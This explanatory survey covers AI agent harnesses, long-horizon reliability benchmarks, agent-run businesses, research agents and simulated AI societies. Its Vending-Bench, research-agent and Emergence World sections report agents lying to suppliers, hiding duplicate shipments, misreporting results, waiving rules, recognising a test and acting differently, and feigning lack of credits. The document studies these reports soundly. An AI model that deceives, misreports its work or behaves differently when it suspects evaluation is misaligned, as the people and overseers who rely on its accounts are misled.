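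Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark that Liu and Han cite, tested more models and also found that scores varied more across models than across harnesses. Scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses with one model, and by 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness. Testing more models than harnesses would widen the second range somewhat even if both mattered equally. In Dan and colleagues' experiment, the harness again affected token use more for some models than for others. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, but GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three harnesses.

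### Older and newer models

Harnesses appear to have mattered more for older models. Guo and colleagues collected published scores on SWE-bench Verified. The table leaves out the results that companies reported for their own private harnesses:

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap | Harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% (SWE-agent) | 38.8% (Agentless) | 15.6 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% (SWE-agent) | 53.6% (PatchPilot) | 20.0 | 6 |
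| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% (mini-SWE-agent) | 63.2% (SWE-agent with more tools) | 10.4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% (mini-SWE-agent) | 72.4% (SWE-agent with more tools) | 7.5 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% (mini-SWE-agent) | 77.6% (OpenHands) | 0.8 | 2 |

Agentless, the best harness for GPT-4o, follows a fixed sequence of finding the fault, repairing it and checking the repair, so the model does not choose its next action. Such a sequence could help a model that is poor at directing its own work, and is less necessary for one that does this well.

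The trend is probably real, but less regular than the table makes it look. The scores come from different teams, which did not always use the same settings for reasoning and retries. The table also covers fewer harnesses for the newer models, and a range over two harnesses tends to be smaller than a range over six. *Harness-Bench* avoids these problems by running every model in every harness. In its results, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B. Even so, the share of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol fully completed varied by 9 points.

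Results from other benchmarks fit the trend less well. On the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, Guo and colleagues found 20 models with results in at least three harnesses, and the median gap between harnesses was 13.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 58.0% in Claude Code to 76.4% in Meta-Harness. These entries used five attempts per task, so noise is not the main problem, but teams submit harnesses they have had time to tune. Zheng and colleagues note that the original experiments with Meta-Harness, which redesigns harnesses automatically, used the same tasks for the redesign and the final score.

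Smaller tests of recent models also found wide gaps between harnesses. *OS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on adapting software to a different operating system, and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 10 of its Linux tasks in SWE-agent and 21 in OpenHands. On the 77 everyday digital tasks of *EverydayBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32.5% in Codex and 13.0% in Qwen Code. The gap was smaller for the newer GPT-6 Sol, which passed 39.0% in Codex and 32.5% in Qwen Code.

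How hard a task is for the model may matter more than the model's age. Claude Opus 5.5 scores about the same in every harness on SWE-bench Verified, partly because it solves almost everything there. Claude Opus 5 solved between a third and a little over half of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4 in most harnesses, and the long runs there gave it many more chances to hit a weakness in the harness.

### Models and the harnesses they trained in

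Training can make a model depend on one harness. Nemotron-3 30B, for example, kept calling tools that weren't available when it had only a command line. Qwen3.8-27B's calls to `read` in Goose seem to be the same problem. Li and colleagues also cite Polar, a project that trained one model inside several harnesses. The training raised the model's score by only 0.6 points in Qwen Code, its own harness, but by 22.6 points in Codex, probably because the model was already adapted to Qwen Code.

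The evidence is mixed on whether frontier models do best in their own company's harness. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 did best in Claude Code on two benchmarks, by 3.5 and 1.1 points, but did 7.9 points better in OpenHands on Terminal-Bench 4. GPT-6 Astra never did best in OpenAI's Codex. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 in DeepSeek's own harness, within the range of its results in the other three harnesses.

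### Elaborate and simple harnesses

In two studies, the features added to newer versions of a harness did not clearly improve task performance. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with one fixed model on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The later releases did not solve significantly more tasks, but they used nearly twice as many tokens. Fifty tasks are too few to reveal a small improvement between two releases, though a large gain over the whole series should have been visible. Liu and Han had a similar result when they ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code. On the hard set, the number of tasks it solved was within one of the current version's total. The same was true of versions without the file-editing tools or without the command line.

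*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found no sign that a richer harness helps with longer jobs. Agents had to carry out chains of 20 requests on the same code, starting a new conversation for each request. Four models ran in mini-SWE-agent and in three richer harnesses, Codex, OpenHands and Pi. None of the 12 combinations of a model and a richer harness completed more chains than the same model did in mini-SWE-agent, and five did significantly worse. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 29 points lower in Codex than in mini-SWE-agent, and it broke existing features more often in all three richer harnesses.

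METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert needs for a task that the model would complete half the time. METR mostly used two harnesses of its own. One is a simple ReAct loop. In the other, Triframe, one model call gives advice before each action, several others propose actions, and more calls rate the proposals. Critics suspected that Claude Code or Codex would give higher results, which gave METR a practical reason to study the harness's effect.

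METR (2026) compared Claude Code with the ReAct loop using Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe using GPT-5. It recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data to judge the uncertainty. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, almost exactly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe probably did at least as well, but the difference was not significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its time horizon.

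The comparison may be a little unfair to the commercial products. People normally use them interactively, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help when there was no user to reply. METR thinks some extra prompting, such as telling the agent not to give up early, could have moderately improved the results. It also did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model that may work better in Codex.

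METR's preliminary results suggested that Claude Opus 4.5 does better in the ReAct loop and GPT-5 in Triframe. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR now chooses a harness for each new model on a small set of development tasks, fixes any spurious failures, and then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set.

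## Reliability in long and open-ended work

METR's time horizon is based on a 50% success rate, but most people who hand work to an agent need it to succeed far more often. Long tasks make this harder because every step is another chance to fail.

### How errors accumulate

If a task has t steps, an agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single error ruins the result, the chance of success is pᵗ. Over 100 steps, an agent with 99% accuracy per step succeeds 37% of the time, and one with 99.9% accuracy per step succeeds 90% of the time.

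Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this formula around to find the longest task that an agent can complete with a given chance of success, s:

```
longest task = ln(s) / ln(p)
```

For a 50% chance of success, this gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 138 at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%. Halving the error rate doubles the length of the task, so a model that improves from 99% to 99.5% on a test of single steps may be able to do tasks twice as long.

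The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the agent never repairs an error, and real agents break both assumptions. A programming agent that runs its tests can find and add a missing import. If it fixed 90% of its errors this way, 99% accuracy would be as good as 99.9%. But an agent also reads its own earlier output at every step, so its past mistakes can lead to new ones.

### Mistakes that cause more mistakes

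Sinha and colleagues measured reliability over many turns with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt gave each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. The models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them, so most of the difficulty came from keeping track of the total.

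To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones containing a chosen share of errors. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. With an error-free history, accuracy was lower on turn 100 than on turn 1, which fits the usual decline in long contexts. Accuracy dropped further as the share of errors in the history rose. Much larger models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect after 100 correct turns but still did worse after incorrect ones. Errors in the history likely reduce accuracy because language models learn to continue a text in the same pattern, and a text full of errors usually continues with more.

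When the Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Showing a model only its most recent turns also helped, although this works only when the agent doesn't need the earlier ones. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals had mixed results, because the checks used up the context window and introduced new arithmetic errors.

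*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes a related weakness. Inserting blocks of text into the context disrupted a counter that the model updated at every step far more than it disrupted the model's work on the current item. A harness can avoid this error by keeping the count in ordinary code.

Sinha and colleagues also read notes on failed runs from three benchmarks with more realistic tasks. One mistake seemed to lead to others in about 48% of failures in the household game ALFWorld, 33% in the simulated store WebShop, and 20% on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. One shopping agent, for example, kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These shares are rough, since an agent can repeat itself for other reasons.

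### Succeeding every time

An agent can also succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests for this with simulated customer service at an airline and an online shop. One language model plays a customer, and the agent must follow the company's rules while using tools to change bookings or orders. At the end, a program compares the company's database with the correct final state.

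Their measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. The more common pass@k is the chance that at least one of the attempts succeeds:

```
pass^k = average over tasks of q^k
pass@k = average over tasks of 1 - (1 - q)^k

q = the agent's chance of success on a given task
```

Suppose two agents each solve 60% of tasks on average. The first has a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt, while the second always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest. The chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds (pass@8) is 99.9% for the first agent and 60% for the second. The chance that all eight succeed (pass^8) is under 2% for the first and still 60% for the second. The first agent is better if a reliable checker can pick out a successful attempt, as Lean does for proofs. A shop that lets an agent issue refunds needs the second,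 because it can't run the same conversation eight times and keep the best one.

GPT-4o solved fewer than half of the τ-bench tasks, and its chance of solving the same online-shop task in all eight attempts (pass^8) was below 25%. Newer models can be much more consistent, at least on short programming tasks. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 on 21 tasks in the web framework Ruby on Rails. It succeeded in 58 of 63 runs and solved 20 of the tasks at least once. If each task was run three times, the model solved 18 or 19 tasks every time.

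Harder tasks give an agent more chances to miss something small. In the September 2026 results in Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*, GPT-6 Astra's attempts at 30 app-development tasks got 82% of the way to a complete solution on average, but only 28% of the attempts succeeded. A programmer might be glad to take over such a partial solution, but an agent working alone has to finish the task itself.

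### Vending machines

*Vending-Bench* tests whether an agent can keep doing simple tasks for a very long time. In the first version, by Backlund and Petersson (2025), agents ordered stock and set prices for a simulated vending machine. Every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in "meltdown" loops, from which they rarely recovered. The failures did not cluster around the time the context window filled up, so a lack of context space probably does not explain them.

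In the second version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers online, orders by email, stocks a vending machine and pays a $2 daily fee. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The harness provides tools for notes and reminders. According to a talk at AI Engineer (2026), a run takes about 2,000 turns, compared with 10 for τ-bench and 75 for a typical programming benchmark.

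These are average final balances, from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and, for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026):

| Model | Approximate balance after a year |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
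| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |

The order in the middle of the table is uncertain, because each model had only five or six runs and the margin for Claude Opus 5 is about $2,100 either way. According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and find good prices by negotiating or changing suppliers. The company estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, so the models still have a lot of room for improvement.

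Claude Fable 5.2 did poorly partly because it recognised the test. It recalled details of the benchmark's paper and suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were traps. 新智元 reports that it placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly, so it paid 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the low score. Even so, the result may understate how well the model would run a business it believed was real.

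It is also hard to tell from a final balance how an agent earned it, a general weakness of such benchmarks that *AutoVend* (2026) points out. Some of the money came from lying, and the benchmark rewards a successful lie in the same way as honest bargaining. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying one supplier $1.35 per soda and asked for a discount to $1.00, which the supplier refused. The model then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched the price. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, so these weren't failures of memory.

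### Businesses with real customers

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for far less than they cost, and it invented an account with the payment service Venmo. On April 1 it insisted it could deliver products in person wearing a blazer and sent panicked messages to security, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures*.

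In the second phase of *Project Vend*, Anthropic moved the shop to Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, gave the agent access to customer records and stock information, and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London, and Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Because the model and the harness changed during the same period, nobody can tell which contributed more to the improvement.

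The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that customers could still manipulate the improved agent. A similar kiosk at the *Wall Street Journal* also had a chief executive agent, but it did no better than the first shop. According to Futurism, it started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) says reporters persuaded it to give away its entire stock. A newsroom full of people who enjoy tricking an agent is a much harder test than a simulated supplier that may overcharge it.

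For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, newer models invented and ran their own online businesses. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon started five each on November 30, 2026. Every business had $1,000, a bank account and a web host, and no human could help, as Faisal (2026) explains in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. After 77 hours, all 15 had lost money:

| Model | Average loss per business | Total sales |
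|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | 1 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything, and an agent that spent nothing would have beaten it. But many good businesses lose money in their first three days, so the result is weak evidence about how these agents would do over a year.

### Freelance projects and original research

Agents have improved quickly at work that a client has already defined. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but it still fell short on most projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about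 21%, so the choice of model seems to matter a lot.

A research project leaves more for the agent to decide. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and had researchers who wrote those papers grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike those it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in the OpenClaw harness, with six days, $3,000 for calls to the model and further credit for running experiments.

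The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. They did all the engineering except for a bug in OpenClaw itself, which the researchers had to fix. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 colleagues had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Subagents misreported results five times, and the orchestrator caught all five.

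Both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The original authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents dropped those ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other abandoned six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

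Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and these reviewers had their own preferred answers. The agents also had to submit a paper whatever they found, which may have encouraged them to write up a negative result. But the reviewers complained about basic problems, such as hand-picked data and conclusions that did not follow, and other experts would probably have objected to these problems too.

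### Model, harness or task

Better models explain much of the progress on long, repetitive work. The Qwen3 experiment is the clearest evidence, because turning on reasoning was enough to stop past errors from causing new ones. Grok's rise from $35 to about $10,500 on *Vending-Bench 2* also suggests that the model made the difference, since the business and its rules stayed the same. Reasoning helped in Kirgis and colleagues' trial runs too, though not enough to get a paper accepted. Without it, Claude Opus 4.8 only skimmed the literature and wrote much worse papers.

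Forgotten instructions are partly a problem with the harness. Both research agents acknowledged the exploration rules early on but later ignored them, and both papers ran over the page limit. Kirgis and colleagues blame this partly on compaction. A program could have counted the pages. The harness had a rule that blocked writing for the first 48 hours, but a subagent could waive it by judging the exploration sufficient. The rule therefore depended on the same kind of judgement that was failing.

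Poor research judgement is harder to blame on the harness. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures. The agent found a more realistic dataset, but it again ran weak experiments and contributed nothing new. It also managed its budget badly, spending all $3,000 in just over two days, whereas the first two agents had left more than half of their money unspent. The researchers had also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the OpenClaw setup after the trial runs, but its changes didn't address the main problems. A better harness might still help, and the study didn't test Fable 5 as the researcher. The rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index is a good reason to expect newer models to do somewhat better.

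The lack of a clear way to check the work probably matters too. A similar setup with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had built and released an iPhone app, where an agent can test whether each part works. It is also much harder to train good taste in research questions by rewarding attempts that pass a check.

However, an AI reviewer had already raised many of the human experts' objections. It read the research agents' drafts over about 15 rounds and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Unlike a failed software test, which identifies something that has to change, the reviews listed fatal flaws next to minor ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important. It is also unclear whether the AI reviewer could recognise good work, since it never saw a paper that deserved to be accepted.

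## Simulated towns and societies

Unlike agents that run shops or write papers, the characters in a simulated town have no task to complete, so researchers study what happens between them: who hears a piece of news, who makes friends, and which rules a group adopts. It is often hard to tell which of these results come from the characters' interactions and which come from the builders' setup or the model's training.

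### The world server

A simulated society needs a program that keeps track of the world. This *world server* holds the *state*, which in Smallville included each character's location, current action and any object in use. The server repeats a cycle:

```
repeat at each time step:
    for each agent:
        observations = people and objects the agent can perceive
        action       = agent(observations)
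    apply the actions to the state
    advance the clock
```

The model works in text, so the program has to describe the town in words and turn the model's output into actions. Park and colleagues stored the town as a tree, in which a house contains a kitchen and the kitchen contains a stove. The program turned the link between kitchen and stove into the sentence "there is a stove in the kitchen". When the model generated a short walk as Eddy Lin's next action, the program prompted it to pick an area Eddy knew about, then a place within that area, until it had picked the garden of his house. Ordinary game code then found a path and moved him there. When Isabella made an espresso, another model call determined that the coffee machine should change from "off" to "brewing coffee".

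Each character has its own copy of the parts of the tree it has seen, and this copy can go out of date. Researchers can edit the state by hand. If they set Isabella's stove to "burning", she notices at the next step, turns it off and makes her breakfast again.

Characters sometimes broke rules that were not included in the simulation's state. A few entered shops after closing time, and some walked into an occupied dormitory bathroom because the model treated dormitory bathrooms as having room for several people. Park and colleagues suggest describing it as a "one-person bathroom". Having the server refuse entry would be more reliable, because the rule would then apply whatever the model generated.

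### Two days in Smallville

Park and colleagues ran the town of 25 characters for two game days, which took several real days and cost thousands of dollars. At the start, only Isabella knew about her party and only Sam Moore knew that he was running for mayor. At the end, the researchers interviewed every character and searched their memory streams for the conversations in which they had heard the news. Thirteen characters knew about the party, including Isabella, and eight knew about Sam's candidacy. None of these characters had made up what they knew. The number of pairs of characters who knew each other rose from about 50 to 222, out of a possible 300.

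Five of the 12 invited characters came to the party. Three others gave reasons for staying away. Rajiv Patel, for example, was busy with an upcoming show. The remaining four said they were interested but had not planned to go that day. Real people do this too, but these characters may have done so because a record was missing from the prompt that generated the day's plan. An observer who judges only whether the behaviour is believable can't distinguish these explanations.

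The researchers had written in Isabella's intention to hold the party and Maria Lopez's crush on Klaus Mueller. The software generated the rest, including the invitations, the decorations and Maria's decision to ask Klaus to come with her. However, ChatGPT's training data presumably included many descriptions of Valentine's Day parties, so the model could draw on how one usually goes. A less familiar event would have been a harder test of whether the characters could coordinate.

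The characters' excessive politeness, which let others' suggestions change Isabella's interests, probably affected these results too. Mei Lin even ended conversations with her husband by saying "It was good talking to you as always". Characters who are happy to chat with everyone will spread news and make acquaintances quickly. The simulated town gained 172 new pairs of acquaintances in two days, which would be surprising in a real town.

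### What the ablation measured

Park and colleagues interviewed the characters after the two days to find out what each part of the architecture contributed. They asked about memories, plans and relationships, and about how the characters would react to hypothetical situations such as a burning breakfast. Four versions of the software answered each question, three of them without access to some or all of the stored records, and so did a crowdworker writing in the character's voice. One hundred people watched a replay of a character's life and ranked the five answers by believability.

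The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that ranks players of online games:

| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full design | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No access to the memory stream | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version without memory. This is good evidence that the records make a character's answers more believable, but it does not show how a town would develop without them. All four versions answered from the same two days, during which every character used the full design. Park and colleagues removed components only for the interview, because separate towns would have diverged and become hard to compare. They think this understates the benefit of the components, which is plausible but untested.

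The human baseline was weak. Each crowdworker watched a replay of one character and then improvised answers as that character. The first author checked whether their answers to a single question were coherent and in character, and had four sets of answers rewritten. Park and colleagues say they did not intend the baseline to represent the best that people can do. The result therefore does not show that the software plays a character better than a good writer.

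"Generative Agents: Interactive Simulacra of Human Behavior" also reports that the full design beat the version without memory by 8.16 standard deviations. The figure is so large because the standard deviation used is TrueSkill's uncertainty about each rating, about 0.7, rather than a measure of how much the judges disagreed. That uncertainty tends to shrink as more people vote, so the same preferences could produce a larger effect size with more judges. Under TrueSkill's standard settings, the gap of 8.68 points between the two versions means that the full design would win about 93% of direct comparisons, which is still a large difference. Its lead of 3 points over the version without reflections means it would win about 69%, a moderate difference.

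### Project Sid

Smallville could pause while the model generated each action. The company Altera wanted characters that could live in *Minecraft* alongside human players, where a slow response might get them killed. Its report, *Project Sid* (2024), describes an architecture called PIANO, in which ten modules run in parallel. The modules include memory, speech, goal setting and social awareness, and all of them read and write a shared record of the agent's state. A module for quick reflexes can use a small neural network and run while a slower module is still generating a goal.

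Parallel modules can contradict each other. Suppose Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe. Her speech module replies "Sure thing!" while her action module sends her off to explore, and Bob tries to mine with a pickaxe he doesn't have. PIANO tries to prevent this with a *cognitive controller*, a module that receives a selection of the shared information, makes the main decision and broadcasts it to the other modules, so that what Abby says depends on what she has decided to do.

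To test whether agents would divide up work, Altera put 30 of them in a village for 20 minutes, all with the same personality and the same goal of surviving and building an efficient village. Their goals soon diverged, and GPT-4o used these goals to classify agents as farmers, miners, guards and engineers. The roles mostly lasted, but not when Altera removed the social module that let agents track each other's intentions. However, the agents started with the locations of a farm, a mine and an animal pasture in their memories, and their model had already learned what people do in villages. *Project Sid* therefore concedes that such agents cannot show how a society would invent its institutions from nothing.

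A tax experiment separated the possible causes better. The law required 25 agents to deposit 20% of their belongings in a community chest, and on average they paid about that much. Three other agents campaigned for or against taxes, and halfway through, the agents voted on amendments. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the amended law lowered the rate to 5–10%, and payments fell to 9%. When Altera left the law unchanged regardless of the vote, payments stayed the same. The campaigners therefore seem to have influenced payments mainly through changes to the written law.

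The evidence on religion is weaker. In a single run with 500 agents, Altera created 20 priests with a strong motivation to spread Pastafarianism, a parody religion whose deity is the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The number of converts rose for two hours without levelling off. However, Altera counted an agent as a convert once it had said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", so an agent that used either term while rejecting the religion would also have counted. Agents could not lose the label, so the total could never fall. Altera also tried runs with more than 1,000 agents, but these overloaded the *Minecraft* server and some agents intermittently stopped responding.

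### From thousands of agents to millions

Simulating 25 characters in Smallville for two days cost thousands of dollars, so a simulation of a million people has to leave a lot out. AgentSociety (2025) has more than 10,000 agents, who travel, work and shop in a virtual city with real geographic data. *YuLan-OneSim* (2025) lists polarisation and disaster response among the topics AgentSociety covers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes AgentSociety's scale to spreading the model's work over many machines and controlling the agents' behaviour more strictly. The stricter control makes the simulation more manageable but leaves less room for behaviour that the designers did not expect.

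*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) supports up to a million agents by simulating a social media site instead of a town. Its world server is a database of users, posts, comments and follows. An agent perceives whatever the site's recommendation system puts in its feed, and can take up to 21 kinds of action, such as posting, liking or muting someone. In the version modelled on Reddit, the server ranks posts with this formula:

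```
score = log10(max(|u - d|, 1)) + sign(u - d) × (t - t0) / 45,000

u, d = upvotes and downvotes
t    = time of posting, in seconds
t0   = a fixed starting date
```

A post made 12.5 hours (45,000 seconds) after another gets one extra point, the same gain as multiplying its net upvotes by ten. A popular post therefore soon disappears from view, regardless of the agents' opinion of it.

OASIS also saves computation by leaving most agents inactive. Each agent has a probability of becoming active in each hour of the day, which can come from a real user's posting history. In the million-agent run, an ordinary user had a 1% chance of activating at each of 60 steps. At that rate, ordinary users would activate 0.6 times on average, and about 55% would never activate. Each step represented three minutes, so the run covered three hours of simulated time. It took up to a week on 24 graphics processors.

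This inactivity is partly realistic, since people don't spend all day on social media. In smaller tests, Yang and colleagues recreated the spread of 198 real posts, each among 100 to 700 users. The simulated spread differed from the real one by about 30% on their error measure, and the chains of reposts were shorter than the real ones. The match got worse when they made every agent active all the time.

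For the million-agent run, Yang and colleagues made up false versions of four true news stories and had the same users post both versions. On all four topics, the agents wrote more posts resembling the false version. Even with a million agents, four pairs of stories are too few to show that falsehood was the reason, because an invented story can also be more surprising or use more distinctive words.

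Other systems simplify further. Yang and colleagues describe AgentTorch, which covers 8.4 million people by having the model simulate types of people, such as a particular age group or gender, and applying the results to everyone of that type. In *S²-MAS*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated 12 million household budgets in Chinese currency, using a small model that picks from a list of options without writing any text. In the main experiment, each household chose, once under each of two sets of conditions, whether to put off a purchase or borrow for part or all of it. Ordinary accounting software then calculated the household's finances for the next 12 months. The 24 million choices took less than four hours on 14 graphics processors.

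The model correctly predicted 74.6% of the answers to real survey questions it had not seen in training, compared with 71.8% for always choosing the most common answer. This run resembles a very large survey more than a town, because the software calculated each household's finances separately and no household could hear about a neighbour's purchase and copy it.

### Emergence World

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran small populations for longer instead of adding agents. It had five towns of ten agents with identical roles, rules and resources, which ran for up to 15 days. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used all four. The agents had more than 120 tools and access to news and the internet, and they had to maintain their energy to stay alive. They could propose laws and pass them with 70% of the vote.

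The server enforced some rules, such as allowing votes only in the town hall. The prohibitions on theft, violence and arson appeared only in the agents' instructions, and the tools for committing these crimes worked. The number of crimes therefore measures how well agents obeyed written rules that the server did not enforce.

Most of these results come from Akkil and colleagues. The crime totals for Gemini, Grok and GPT-5-mini are from Angelo (2026), who covered the experiment for *Fortune* in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*:

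| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 15 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Grok's town died out within four days. GPT-5-mini's agents lasted a week and, according to Angelo, forgot to prioritise their own survival. Grok's and Gemini's towns both averaged about 46 crimes a day, but everybody in Gemini's town survived, so violence alone does not explain why towns died out.

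Claude's town was the most orderly, but also had the most confirmed deceptions. Typically, an agent announced that it had no credits left and would shut down unless somebody sent it one, while the server's records showed that it still had some. Another language model had flagged possible deceptions, which Akkil and colleagues checked against these records. Only 12 of the mixed town's 28 flags were confirmed, and some of the others were true reports of crimes.

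Claude's total is high partly because its agents lived longer. Its ten agents lived for 15 days, or 150 agent-days, and averaged 0.12 confirmed deceptions per agent-day. Grok's agents lived for at most 40 agent-days, so their rate was at least 0.10.

The agents in Claude's town cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. They may have settled their differences beforehand, but the result also resembles Isabella's habit of accepting every suggestion for her party. The agents in the mixed town argued more. After most of them had died, the survivors approved a plan to create a new agent called Lux and published a letter welcoming it. The town's records listed the plan as implemented, but Lux never appeared.

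### One run per town

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and published the figures from one representative run. They report that the general outcome was the same each time, although the numbers varied. This makes the largest contrasts believable. If Claude's town was peaceful and Gemini's was violent in every run, chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 0 and 683 crimes.

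Smaller differences are much harder to interpret. The ten agents in a town react to each other, and one arson attack can lead to a week of revenge, so each town is a single observation rather than ten independent ones. In the mixed town, two agents running on Gemini committed 216 of the 237 crimes, while a third agent on the same model committed three. If one of the two had died on the first day, the total might have been very different, so a single run can show that an outcome is possible but not how often it happens.

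The same problem affects the paper's most interesting claim, that agents change their behaviour to match the population around them. Crimes made up 4.6% of the actions of Grok's agents in their own town, but only 0.4% in the mixed one. This would be an important result for anyone who tests models one at a time. However, the mixed town had only three Grok agents, who filled three of the ten roles. Claude's crime rate rose from zero to 0.04% in the mixed town, but that was three crimes by one agent. Repeating the mixed town many times while rotating the models through the roles would be a much better test.

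Akkil and colleagues chose cheaper models to keep costs down, and they do not present the results as a ranking. The same companies' strongest models could produce quite different outcomes.

### Moltbook

Moltbook was a much larger society with no experimental controls. It opened on January 28, 2026, as a Reddit-like discussion site where only AI agents were supposed to post. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They appeared to debate their own consciousness, publish manifestos against humanity and found Crustafarianism, a religion about crustaceans. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

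Most agents ran in OpenClaw, the general-purpose harness that also ran the research agents. Their owners installed a file of instructions for using Moltbook, and a timer called the *heartbeat* made each agent visit the site regularly. But people could at any time tell their agents what to post. A security flaw also let outsiders post as any agent. The security firm Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed.

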